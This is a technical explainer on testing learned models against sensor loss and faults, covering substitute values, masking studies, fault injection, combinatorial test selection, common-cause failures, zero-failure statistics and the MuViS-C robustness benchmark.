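Some test platforms can inject faults at more than one point. *AD-EYE* (2019) describes a simulation platform in which engineers can create dead pixels in the simulated camera or alter the messages between software modules. Using both methods helps engineers locate a weakness. If the car handles an altered camera image but not the loss of the message "pedestrian at 20 metres", the weakness is in the planning software that receives the message.

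### Substitute values

Suppose a temperature channel had a mean of 70 degrees and a standard deviation of 10 in the training data. The standard deviation measures how far readings typically lie from the mean. Many models receive normalised values, which a program computes from each reading x:

z = (x − 70) / 10

Suppose a temperature sensor's readings have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Normalisation turns a reading of 80 into 1 and a reading of 70 into 0. If the tester writes a zero into the raw data, the model receives −7, which is seven standard deviations below the mean. If temperatures followed a bell curve, a reading that low would occur about once in 800 billion readings. If the tester writes the zero after normalisation, the model receives 0, the same value it would receive for an average temperature. Two teams can therefore both report that they "zeroed" the temperature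 even though one ran a much more severe test than the other.

The table shows the options for a sensor that fails just after a reading of 84 degrees.

| Substitute | Raw value | Value after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in the raw data | 0 | −7 |
| Zero after normalisation | equivalent to 70 | 0 |
| Training mean | 70 | 0 |
| Last good reading | 84 | 1.4 |
| Sentinel of −999 | −999 | −106.9 |
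| Learned placeholder | none | set during training |
| Availability flag | any of the above | the same value, plus a 0 for "missing" |

A sentinel is a reserved number, such as −999, that means "no reading". Models built from decision trees often work with sentinels because they only compare values with thresholds, and −999 is below all of them. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, so the same number can outweigh every other channel.

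For images, too, setting values to zero has a different effect before and after normalisation. A common normalisation for photographs uses a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A black pixel then becomes −2.1, while a zero after normalisation corresponds to medium brightness. An all-black image imitates a covered lens, whereas setting all normalised values to zero gives a uniformly grey image that hardly any broken camera would produce.

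The training mean is a common substitute for a lost reading, in operation as well as in testing. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) describes it as the typical fallback when a monitoring network loses a sensor. The mean is rarely an implausible value, but it can hide an emergency. If the mean temperature in the training data is 70 degrees and the true temperature climbs to 110, the model still receives 70.

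The last good reading is closer to the true value at first and becomes less reliable with time. It works for a gap of a few seconds in a quantity that changes slowly, such as the temperature of a large tank, but not for a car's camera in moving traffic.

The best substitute for missing readings differs between studies. *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks* (2025) tested models that estimate how long a machine or battery will last, and found that the mean consistently worked better than zeros or linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the readings on either side of a gap. In Gupta's fusion experiment, repeating the last reading worked best for short gaps. A live system can't interpolate during a gap because the next reading hasn't arrived, and interpolation can't fill a channel that is missing from start to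 finish.

A learned placeholder is a number, or for a camera a list of numbers, that replaces a missing input inside the model. Training adjusts it together with the model's weights. Developers can only obtain a placeholder by hiding that input during training, so a tester cannot add one to a trained model.

An availability flag is an extra input that indicates whether a value was measured or substituted. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, the forecasting model receives the list of failed sensors along with the substitute values. The model in *Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* (2025), which interprets recordings of brain activity, instead uses the flags to skip missing samples and relies on what it has learned about how the activity develops over time. A flag does not help a model if every input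 was marked "present" during training, because the model could not learn what "missing" implies.

A safety test should use the substitute that the finished system will produce. If the camera's software driver repeats the last frame after a crash, the tester should repeat it too, no matter how well the model copes with zeros. The right substitute can differ between sensors in the same car. To imitate a crashed driver, Possenti and colleagues' toolkit repeats the last good image for a camera but delivers an empty point cloud for a lidar and a scan of zeros for a radar. These defaults are plausible, but engineers still have to find out what their own drivers do.

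### Separating lost information from a bad substitute

A masked model can do worse because it lacks information or because it has not learned to work with the substitute. Two older driving studies provide the numbers needed to distinguish these causes, because each also reports results for models trained without the missing sensor.

*Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models* (Mohta, Chou and colleagues, 2021) studied a model from Uber's former self-driving division that combined lidar, radar and a front camera to detect road users and predict their movements. The data came from dense city traffic and included more than three million frames. To simulate a loss, the researchers set the model's final internal features for the camera or radar to zero. They replaced lidar intensity, the strength of the reflected laser light, with a "sentinel" equal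 to the training mean rather than an extreme value like −999. They always kept the lidar's point positions because the model needed them to line up the data from the other sensors.

The table gives average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Missing input | Road users | All inputs | Trained without the input | Trained with it, then masked |
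|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Vehicles | 85.8% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| Camera | Cyclists | 72.9% | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Lidar intensity | Cyclists | 72.9% | 71.6% | 63.7% |

A model trained without radar detected vehicles as well as the full model did, so the fall to 81.2% must come from how the full model had learned to use radar rather than from a lack of information about the vehicles. For lidar intensity, the missing information accounts for 1.3 points and the model's dependence on it for another 7.9, even though the substitute was the training mean, an inconspicuous value. Missing information mattered more within the camera's field of view, where the score for cyclists fell from 79.1% to about 74.5% in both the masked model and the model trained without a camera.

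Mohta and colleagues also compared masking the camera image with masking the camera's features, in models trained to tolerate one or the other. Masking the features gave better results, both with all sensors working and with the camera missing. They think this is probably because a blank image still passes through the camera's part of the network, whose learned weights turn it into some pattern of features. Zeroing the features bypasses that part.

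Feature masking, which sets features to zero, works well for designing a model but may not be a valid way to test a car. A broken camera delivers a black image, an old image or nothing, and the features become zero only if other software detects the loss and sets them to zero. Results from feature masking therefore apply to cars that have this software, which needs to be tested separately.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 33 models on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Three of the models combined cameras and lidar. The researchers simulated a camera failure by setting every pixel to zero. They had planned to simulate a lidar failure by removing all lidar points, but this reduced the overall detection score to zero, so they kept only the points in a 90-degree wedge in front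 of the car.

Even with the wedge, the average precision of the BEVFusion model fell by 89%, from 0.685 to 0.079, and that of TransFusion fell by 95%, from 0.645 to 0.034. Without camera images, the three combined models lost between 9% and 15%.

In the lidar test, the cameras still covered the full circle around the car, and their images contained useful information. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scored 0.356, more than four times the score of the combined version when it had all its cameras but only a quarter of its lidar view. Xie and colleagues suggest that lidar data dominate during training, so the models learn to make little use of the images. The comparison supports this, although the camera-only version was trained for exactly the task it faced.

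The wedge makes the result hard to use in a safety argument, because a lidar with a view of only the road ahead is partly obstructed, while a dead lidar sends no points at all. The percentages therefore understate what a total loss would do to these models. Xie and colleagues report both that the score falls to zero and that the models can't "operate" without lidar, which leaves open whether the software crashed or ran normally and found nothing. The difference matters in a car because other software can easily detect that a program has crashed, but an empty list of obstacles looks the same as a clear road.

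### What a masking test leaves out

Masking assumes that a well-formed substitute arrives at every time step and that the rest of the system runs as before. Real software often does not behave this way when an input disappears.

- Time-outs: a program that combines camera, radar and lidar data may wait for a complete set. If the camera stops, the program can hold back the radar and lidar data too, and the model loses three inputs through one loose cable.
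- Stale buffers: the piece of memory that holds the latest data may keep supplying its old contents.
- Preprocessing crashes: some programs normalise a signal with the standard deviation of its most recent values. A frozen sensor makes this zero, and the division fails or produces a NaN. An empty lidar scan can stop a program that looks for the nearest point.

Tests should also cover the delay between the loss and the software's response to it. Suppose the software waits 0.3 seconds before it declares the camera lost, and only then sends the substitute and sets the availability flag to "missing". For three frames, the model receives an old image and a flag still set to "present", while a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres. A tester who sets the flag at the exact moment of the loss leaves this period untested.

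A sudden substitute can also look like a real event. If a temperature reading changes from 84 degrees to a substituted zero in one second, any feature based on the rate of change registers a fall of 84 degrees per second. Repeating the last good reading avoids the jump at the start but may cause one at the end. If a tank warms from 84 to 100 degrees during the gap, the reading jumps by 16 degrees when the sensor returns. Tests that stop before the input recovers miss this jump.

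Engineers can cover much of this with hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real control computer runs the real software while a simulator supplies the sensor data and responds to the computer's commands. ASAM recommends testing in pure simulation first because it is faster and mistakes are cheaper to correct. It also warns that such tests can reproduce only the expected effect of a sensor failure on the model. *A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems*, which describes one hardware-in-the-loop set-up, notes that ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, highly recommends fault injection at several stages of development.

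Fault injection must keep up with a running system. Abboush, Bamal and colleagues (2022) developed a framework for this in *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis*. *Intelligent Fault Detection and Classification Based on Hybrid Deep Learning Methods* describes injecting eight kinds of sensor and communication fault in real time without changing the vehicle model. Leaving the model unchanged avoids a common problem with fault injection, where code added for the test can alter the timing under study.

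*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) measured the effect of lost camera frames in a hardware-in-the-loop set-up. A workstation simulated the traffic and sent images at 10 frames per second to a small computer suited to vehicles, which returned 100 control commands per second. The researchers delayed the images' time stamps, and a frame counted as lost when its delay exceeded what the perception software could tolerate. The table shows how often a driving system with separate modules for perception, planning and control completed its task.

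| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Sharp turn | 100.00% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |

When a tenth of the frames were missing, the car still followed another vehicle successfully in 94% of runs but completed barely half of its overtaking manoeuvres. A test of vehicle following alone would have made the fault look almost harmless. The percentages don't show whether the lost frames were isolated or formed one long gap.

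Yuan and Kurdahi mainly wanted to save engineers from writing such tests by hand. They trained a language model to turn an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault into a runnable test, and estimate that this cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests reproduced the general trend but overestimated the success rate in the most severe case in the table, at 62.33% for overtaking with 10% frame loss. A team could use them to find weaknesses and then repeat the important cases with hand-written tests.

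In this set-up, a simulator sent the images over a network cable, so the test excluded the camera, its connector and probably the driver software that would normally read the camera. Engineers can fill part of this gap by unplugging the camera on a parked car and recording every value that reaches the model, from the last good frame until after they reconnect it. They can then replay the same delays, stale frames and substitute values in thousands of cheaper tests.

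## Which losses to test, and how many runs are needed

Engineers can run out of time if they try to test every loss, even when each test is quick. A machine with twelve sensors has 12 possible single losses, 66 pairs and 220 triples. Since each sensor is either working or missing, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and 4,095 of them lack at least one sensor. At one minute per run, a computer could test all 4,095 in under three days.

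Failure modes and timing multiply the cases further. If each sensor can fail in five ways, such as going silent, freezing or drifting, it has six possible states, counting normal operation. The twelve sensors then have about 2.2 billion faulty combinations, which would take over 4,000 years to run. If each fault can also start at any of ten moments in a recording, there are 600 cases for single losses and 165,000 for pairs.

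A team therefore has to choose, and no single rule for choosing is enough.

| Rule | Cases for twelve sensors | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test every single loss | 12 | Harm that takes two losses |
| Test every pair | 66 | Harm that takes three or more |
| Test groups that share a cause | One per shared fuse, clock, switch and so on | Links that nobody has noticed |
| Test the most probable patterns | As many as the budget allows | Rare but severe patterns |
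| Search for the worst pattern | Depends on the search | Cases the search never reaches |

### Why single losses are not enough

Suppose a model adds up contributions of 4, 3, 1 and −2 from four sensors and reports an obstacle if the total is positive. With all four sensors, the total is 6. Removing any one of them leaves 2, 3, 5 or 8, so the model passes every single-loss test. But losing the sensors that contribute 4 and 3 leaves −1, and the model misses the obstacle.

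The other five pairs leave 1, 4, 2, 5 and 7, so the average over all six pairs is 3, well above zero. A model whose sensors contributed 1.5 each would have the same total and the same average, but no pair of losses would make it fail. The two models would look the same in a test report that gave only the average, so the report should also give the worst result and the pair that caused it.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treated this as a game. A designer picks the model's weights, and an opponent then deletes the K features that do the most damage, setting them to zero. For an example with features x and correct answer y, which is +1 or −1, the worst-case penalty is:

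h(w, x, y) = max over α of [1 − y w·(x ∘ (1 − α))]₊

Here w holds the weights, and α is a row of zeros and ones with exactly K ones, which mark the deleted features. The symbol ∘ multiplies two rows entry by entry, and [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1. The designer looks for the weights that make the worst case as mild as possible:

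min over w of ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ h(w, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The term ½‖w‖² discourages large weights, and C sets how much the penalties count against it.

When a model adds up contributions, the opponent does the most damage by deleting the K largest contributions to the correct answer, which are easy to find. In the example with K = 2, the opponent deletes 4 and 3, and the penalty rises from 0 to 2. With K = 1, the penalty stays at 0.

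This version lets the opponent delete different features from each example, but a dead sensor stays dead for the whole journey. Globerson and Roweis also considered deleting the same features from all examples, which is less pessimistic and closer to a sensor failure. They found no more efficient way to solve this than trying every combination, which is impractical for the hundreds of pixels in an image but easy for 66 pairs of sensors.

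They trained classifiers on 50 images of each handwritten digit, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image at random. The worst-case method lost less accuracy than a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. But they tuned both methods on images with the same number of missing pixels as the test images, and the designer of a real system doesn't know in advance how much will go missing.

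Later work offers guarantees, but of a limited kind. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* proves statistical risk bounds for a related training method. Such bounds limit the expected error and don't promise a correct answer in any particular case. *RS-Del* (2023) gives a guarantee for individual inputs that are sequences. It classifies many copies of a sequence, each with elements deleted at random, and takes the most common answer. Suppose a share μ of the copies gives that answer, and each element has a probability p of deletion. If the sequence then loses k elements, the share is still at least:

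(μ − 1 + pᵏ) / pᵏ

With μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the answer keeps its majority for any loss of up to 21 elements. This guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level because μ is estimated from a limited number of copies. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the approach to deletion rates that vary with the input.

These certificates don't transfer directly to sensors. *RS-Del* uses malware detection as its case study, where deleting part of a sequence makes it shorter. A lost sensor instead leaves a gap that a substitute value has to fill. The classifier must also work with most of its input missing, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

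In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so adding up separate contributions no longer finds the worst pair. Removing the most damaging sensor at each step can miss it too. Suppose a score is 3 × max(a, b) + c, all three values are 1, a lost value becomes 0, and a vehicle brakes when the score is above 2. Losing a or b alone doesn't change the score, because the maximum is still 1. A step-by-step search therefore removes c first, then a, and ends with a score of 3. Losing a and b together lowers the score to 1, and the vehicle doesn't brake.

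With twelve sensors, running all 66 pairs avoids this problem. A guided search may be the only practical way to test finer details, such as a fault's severity or exact timing. Tian and colleagues' tool FADE, for example, uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next faults. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, since it may never have reached the dangerous cases.

### Combining losses with other conditions

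Software testers have long faced more combinations than they can test. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, argue that most software failures depend on only a few factors. In a NASA database system, 67% of the failures depended on a single value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. No failure in the systems they studied depended on more than six. They warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

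The main tool is a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any chosen number of settings appears at least once. For ten on/off settings, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings, while testing all possible combinations would take 1,024.

Fewer tests are needed because each one tries many combinations. This is a problem when "off" means a lost sensor, because many of the 13 tests would remove around half of the sensors at once. A well-designed vehicle would then stop, and the tester would learn nothing about losing two sensors while the other eight still worked.

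Covering arrays are more useful for combining one loss with circumstances such as the manoeuvre, which made a large difference in Yuan and Kurdahi's tests. Suppose a team wants to combine twelve single losses with four failure modes, three start times, three kinds of weather, two light levels and three manoeuvres. Testing every combination would take 2,592 runs. Covering every pair of values from different factors takes at least 48, because there are 48 combinations of loss and failure mode, and a good generator should need few more.

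The rule that failures involve only a few factors is less certain to hold for learned models. The evidence for it comes from conventional software, such as that in medical devices and web browsers, where a bug may appear only when two or three conditions in the code are met. A neural network combines many inputs in every calculation, so a failure could depend on small changes in a large number of them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but notes that they can't guarantee finding every defect.

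Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, apply the idea to choosing test data for learned models. They check which combinations of labels, such as weather and lighting, are missing from a dataset, and discard implausible ones, since a tool may suggest sun, snow and a rainbow in one picture. They then favour new data on which the model does worse, because the aim is to find defects. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the failure rate on such data is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use.

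### Losses with a shared cause

Some pairs of losses are far more likely than others. Suppose a plant has two pressure gauges, and each is unavailable with probability 0.001, or about nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, the probability that both are unavailable is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is about half a minute a year.

Now suppose 5% of each gauge's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a blockage in the pipe that connects them to the process. Then the probability of losing both is:

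0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The probability of losing both gauges is then about 5 in 100,000, or 27 minutes a year, which is 51 times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. If each gauge were ten times as reliable but 5% of failures were still shared, the probability of losing both would fall by a factor of only ten, rather than the hundred expected from independent failures.

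Engineers call the shared fraction β. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain how to estimate it with a checklist from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For sensors, the checklist gives values from 1% to 10%, which would put the chance of losing both gauges between about 1 and 10 in 100,000. Rausand and Lundteigen also report criticism that many of the checklist's 37 questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Calculating with the whole range is safer than relying on a single value.

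The β model assumes that a shared cause disables every sensor in the group. Under that assumption, adding a third gauge lowers the probability of losing every gauge only from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a more detailed model in its risk handbook, with a separate fraction for each number of simultaneous failures. Suppose that, of 100 recorded failure events in a group of three gauges, 95 disabled one gauge, three disabled two and two disabled all three. If staff check the gauges at staggered times, the probability of losing all three under this model is about 2 in 100,000.

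The same arithmetic helps to decide which patterns to test. With twelve independent sensors, each unavailable with probability 0.001, the probability of losing exactly two is about 6.5 in 100,000, counting all 66 pairs. If two of the sensors share a fuse that fails with probability 5 in 100,000, losing that one pair is nearly as likely as all of these combined. If the fuse supplies three sensors, losing those three is over 200 times as likely as losing any three through independent failures, and a team that tested every pair but no larger groups would miss it.

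Besides parts such as fuses, sensors can share software, location, installers and maintenance procedures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen. Using different designs protects less against sensors failing together than it seems to. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, according to the NRC, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. A camera and a lidar with the same type of connector could also fail together.

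Learned models can also fail at the same time even when all their sensors are working. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers of different designs on separate data. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would mean that they always failed on the same images. Giving the networks different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not remove it. If two models each failed with probability 0.001 and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would fail together about 6 times in 10,000. These were small academic image tasks, so the figure may not apply to vehicles, but it is a reason not to assume that a backup model will be right when the main one is wrong.

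### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a vehicle passes every one of n independent tests with its camera disconnected. Its true probability of failure, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. To claim at most 1 failure in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, 3,000 runs would pass without a failure only about 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the team needs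 about 4,600 runs.

A single failure raises the number of runs required for 95% confidence to about 4,740. If the team repairs the model after a failure, the earlier runs no longer count in full, because they tested a different model.

The number of runs needed also depends on what the team wants to claim. Suppose it tests 12 single losses with 250 clean runs each. The 3,000 runs together support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the average failure rate across the 12 sensors. For any one sensor, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 separately for each of the 12 single losses and 66 pairs, the team would need 234,000 clean runs.

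Adding up many separate limits can exaggerate the danger, since the true rates are unlikely to all be at their limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism compounds when analysts combine probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious limits may backfire in later decisions. For example, a fallback with 300 clean runs has a limit ten times as high as one with 3,000, even if the two are equally safe. The paper recommends starting instead from an explicit estimate based on all available knowledge, but for a new learned model there may be little relevant experience to draw on.

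A team can instead draw loss patterns at random according to their real probabilities to estimate an overall failure rate. But a pattern that makes up 1 in 10,000 losses has a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 runs. Testers can include rare patterns more often and weight the results to correct for it. If losing the camera and radar together makes up 1 in 1,000 losses but half of the test runs, each failure in those runs counts as 0.002 of a failure. The rule of three does not apply directly to weighted runs. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses adaptive sampling of perception errors to estimate the probability of rare failures. To keep the problem manageable, it treats everything except the perception system's output as deterministic.

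Direct testing is impractical for very rare events. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that German drivers covered at least 250 million kilometres per death in 2019, so a vehicle would need to drive about 750 million kilometres without a death to support a claim of equal safety. Testing redundant parts separately takes far fewer runs if the parts fail independently. If a system fails only when two such parts both fail, a target of one failure in a million cases requires each part to fail at most once in 1,000. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, each part then needs about 3,700 runs without a failure, compared with 3 million for the whole system. This calculation doesn't hold when failures are correlated, as the errors of their own networks were.

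These numbers all require independent runs, and frames from one recording are not independent. They show the same street, weather and road users, and if the camera is dead in one frame, it is usually dead in the next. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) analysed 25,200 lidar frames, or 1.4 hours of driving, and found serious misses in 17 frames from only three events. The rate is about 12 misses per hour if every frame counts separately, but about 2 if each event counts once.

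The cause of an error also matters. *The missing link* (2021) considers a detector that puts an oncoming car in the wrong place. It treats the errors as independent from frame to frame if rain or snow causes them, but if the car's reflective surface causes them, they will keep recurring.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If there were no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.05% counting by frame and 2% counting by scene. To estimate uncertainty, the study repeatedly drew whole scenes at random and recalculated the results. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) did the same with the 704 videos behind its 27,000 trials. Only 352 actors appeared in those videos, so even separate recordings can share an actor.

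Redrawing scenes works only if the tests include some failures. If every scene passed, every new selection will pass too, and the estimated range for the failure rate will be zero to zero. The rule of three still gives an upper limit in that case, with n as the number of separate scenes.

Replaying the same recordings with more losses adds results but no new traffic situations. A team that runs 150 scenes with each of the 78 single and paired losses gets 11,700 results from only 150 situations. These runs are useful for comparing losses, but to support a claim that the failure rate in traffic is at most 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 separate scenes, all without a failure.

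## Measuring degradation in the model and in the whole system

After a test, the tester has results with all inputs intact and results with a fault, and needs a number for the difference. Several reasonable ways of calculating it can rank the same models in opposite orders. The tester also has to decide whether to measure the model's output, such as an estimated temperature, or the behaviour of the whole system, such as whether a car hits something.

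### Five measures and what they hide

For a model that estimates a quantity, most measures start from the root mean square error:

E = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here ŷᵢ is the model's estimate for example i, yᵢ is the true value and N is the number of examples. E_clean is the error with all inputs intact, and E(d, c, s) is the error when failure mode d affects channel c at severity s. E_guess is the error from always guessing the average of the training data.

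| Measure | Formula | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error under fault | average of E(d, c, s) over all tested faults | A few very bad faults among many mild ones |
| Relative error | mean error under fault / E_clean | Whether the model was any good to begin with |
| Share of performance retained | E_clean / mean error under fault | The same |
| Worst case | largest E(d, c, s) | How unlikely that fault is |
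| Crossing severity | smallest s at which any E(d, c, s) ≥ E_guess | How many faults reach this point, and how bad they get beyond it |

Brandt and colleagues report the mean error, the relative error and the crossing severity in their benchmark, MuViS-C, where severity runs from 0 to 1. Their results for estimating heart rate from a wristband show how far these measures can disagree. In this task, always guessing the same heart rate gives an error of about 22.8 beats per minute.

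| Model | Clean error | Mean error under fault | Relative error | Share retained | Crossing severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 2.41 | 5.27 | 2.19 | 46% | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | 9.51 | 12.38 | 1.30 | 77% | 0.50 |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.32 | 10.25 | 1.10 | 91% | 0.05 |

ModernTCN has the highest relative error of the three, because faults more than double its error on average. PatchTSMixer has the lowest, but its error with every sensor working is larger than ModernTCN's average error with a faulty one. Despite its low average relative error, PatchTSMixer does no better than a constant guess under at least one of the single-channel faults, even at the lowest severity in the benchmark.

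The share of performance a model retains under faults depends on whether the tester averages the errors or the shares. Suppose a model has an error of 1 on clean data, 1 under one fault and 9 under another. The mean error under faults is 5, so the model retains 1/5, or 20%, of its performance. Averaging the shares for each fault instead gives (1 + 1/9)/2, or 56%. The robustness score in Gupta's fusion study also averages ratios, so one disastrous fault can lower it only a little.

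### The MuViS-C benchmark

MuViS-C covers nine datasets from six fields. Two concern dust in Beijing's air, and three contain recordings of racing cars, from which the model estimates the cars' sideways speed. The others cover heart rate, battery charge, tyre temperature and the concentration of a chemical in a simulated plant. The datasets have between 6 and 33 input channels.

Brandt and colleagues trained six kinds of model on each dataset. Two of them, XGBoost and CatBoost, are tree models. The other four are neural networks for time series. ModernTCN is a convolutional network, xLSTM-Mixer is derived from the LSTM, TST is a transformer, and PatchTSMixer cuts each series into short pieces and mixes them with simple layers.

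Each test applies one failure mode to one channel and leaves the rest intact. The ten failure modes are bias, noise, outliers, a hard fault, and two versions each of drift, scaling and trimming. Severity has 20 levels, from 0.05 to 1, and the same scale works for all channels because they are normalised. At severity 1, a bias adds three standard deviations to every reading, a drift grows to three standard deviations by the end of the time window, and a hard fault holds the channel at three standard deviations above its mean. Each model therefore needs 1,200 tests for 6 channels or 6,600 for 33.

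The table summarises the results with geometric means. The geometric mean of nine values is the ninth root of their product, and a single extreme value affects it less than it would an ordinary average. A clean error of 1 would mean that a model was the most accurate on every dataset.

| Model | Clean error relative to the best model | Relative error under fault |
|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.027 | 2.112 |
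| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.222 | 1.529 |
| CatBoost | 1.297 | 1.385 |
| TST | 1.329 | 1.716 |
| XGBoost | 1.449 | 1.281 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.889 | 1.395 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data in six of the nine datasets, but it had the largest relative error under fault, while XGBoost had the smallest. Much of the gap comes from the battery data, where faults multiplied ModernTCN's error by 9.2. Without the battery data, the relative error is still about 1.76 for ModernTCN and 1.20 for XGBoost.

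Brandt and colleagues suggest that the structure of tree models makes them resilient, though they did not test why. One plausible reason is that trees split on thresholds, so once a faulty reading has passed the highest one, a larger fault makes no further difference. A neural network, by contrast, may respond more and more strongly as the fault grows.

The effect on error also varied widely between failure modes. Soft trimming, in which readings beyond a limit follow the true value only weakly, was the mildest, with a relative error of 1.073 averaged over the six models and three further versions of TST. The hard fault was the worst, at 1.922. Part of the difference between modes comes from how severity is defined. At severity 0.5, a bias shifts every reading by 1.5 standard deviations, but trimming affects only readings more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is about 13%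 of them if they follow a bell curve. The figures therefore don't prove that a saturated sensor is safer than a biased one of comparable size.

Rankings changed from one dataset to the next. ModernTCN had the lowest mean error under fault for heart rate but the highest for tyre temperature, where its error rose from 2.36 to 11.39 degrees, 38% worse than a constant guess. XGBoost's error in the same tests rose from 3.74 to 4.44 degrees. The wristband results would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model for the tyres, though the tyre dataset is small, with only 280 test examples.

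XGBoost's relative error of only 1.007 on the chemical plant is weak evidence that it is robust. Its error on clean data is 76% of a constant guess's error, so it has little accuracy to lose. The plant also has 33 channels, and the average effect of faults across them will be small if the model uses only a few. For the battery, XGBoost's clean error is about a tenth of the constant guess's error. Faults more than double it, but the model still does far better than the constant guess.

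Brandt and colleagues compared the models' ranks across datasets to check whether the differences between models could be due to chance. If all models were equally robust, differences in relative error as large as these would arise in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. For the crossing severity, the figure is 187 in 1,000, so the benchmark gives little basis for saying which model collapses first. The crossing severity is a minimum over more than a thousand tests and therefore depends on a single result, so it is unreliable for comparing models, though still useful as a warning about one.

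The three further versions of TST were trained in ways meant to prepare them for faults. This training lowered the relative error from 1.716 to between 1.253 and 1.482, but raised the error on clean data by 20% to 33%. The version trained with input channels masked at random improved the least, but it performed best of all when a detector identified the faulty channel and software replaced its values with their training mean, as the masking had done during training. Its relative error was then 1.034, compared with 1.718 for the ordinary TST.

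The figure of 1.034 assumes that a detector always finds the faulty channel and never raises a false alarm, and that the replacement covers the whole time window, including readings from before the fault. Without a detector, the same model had a relative error of 1.890 when a channel became noisy, slightly worse than the ordinary TST's 1.839. A model with a low relative error can still have a high absolute error. With one channel replaced by its mean, the dropout-trained model estimated heart rate with an average error of 13.2 beats per minute. ModernTCN's error more than tripled in the same test, but only to 8.2 beats per minute.

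Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one faulty sensor at a time and only one severity scale, with a maximum of three standard deviations. Biases, drifts and frozen values all go upwards, so the tests don't cover sensors that read too low. They also omit gaps and delays. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so the variation between runs is unknown. The nine datasets are not fully independent, because three come from the same motorsport collection and two from the same air-quality data.

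### What happens when the output acts on the world

MuViS-C is an open-loop test, so a wrong estimate of tyre temperature has no effect on the next reading. In a moving car, a wrong steering command changes the next camera image, and later commands can correct the mistake or add to it.

A simple model of lane keeping shows the difference. Let x be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, e the sideways error that a fault adds at each time step, and k the fraction of the existing offset that the controller corrects per step:

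x(t+1) = (1 − k) · x(t) + e

Suppose a fault pushes a car e = 1 centimetre further off course at each step, and the controller corrects a fraction k = 0.1 of the offset. The offset grows until the correction equals the error, at e/k = 10 centimetres, so the car drives slightly off-centre but stays in its lane. If the fault also prevents the controller from detecting the offset, k is zero and the car is a metre off course after 100 steps. If the fault lasts for only one step and the controller works, the 1-centimetre offset shrinks to about a third of a centimetre within ten steps. An open-loop test measures e but can't measure k directly.

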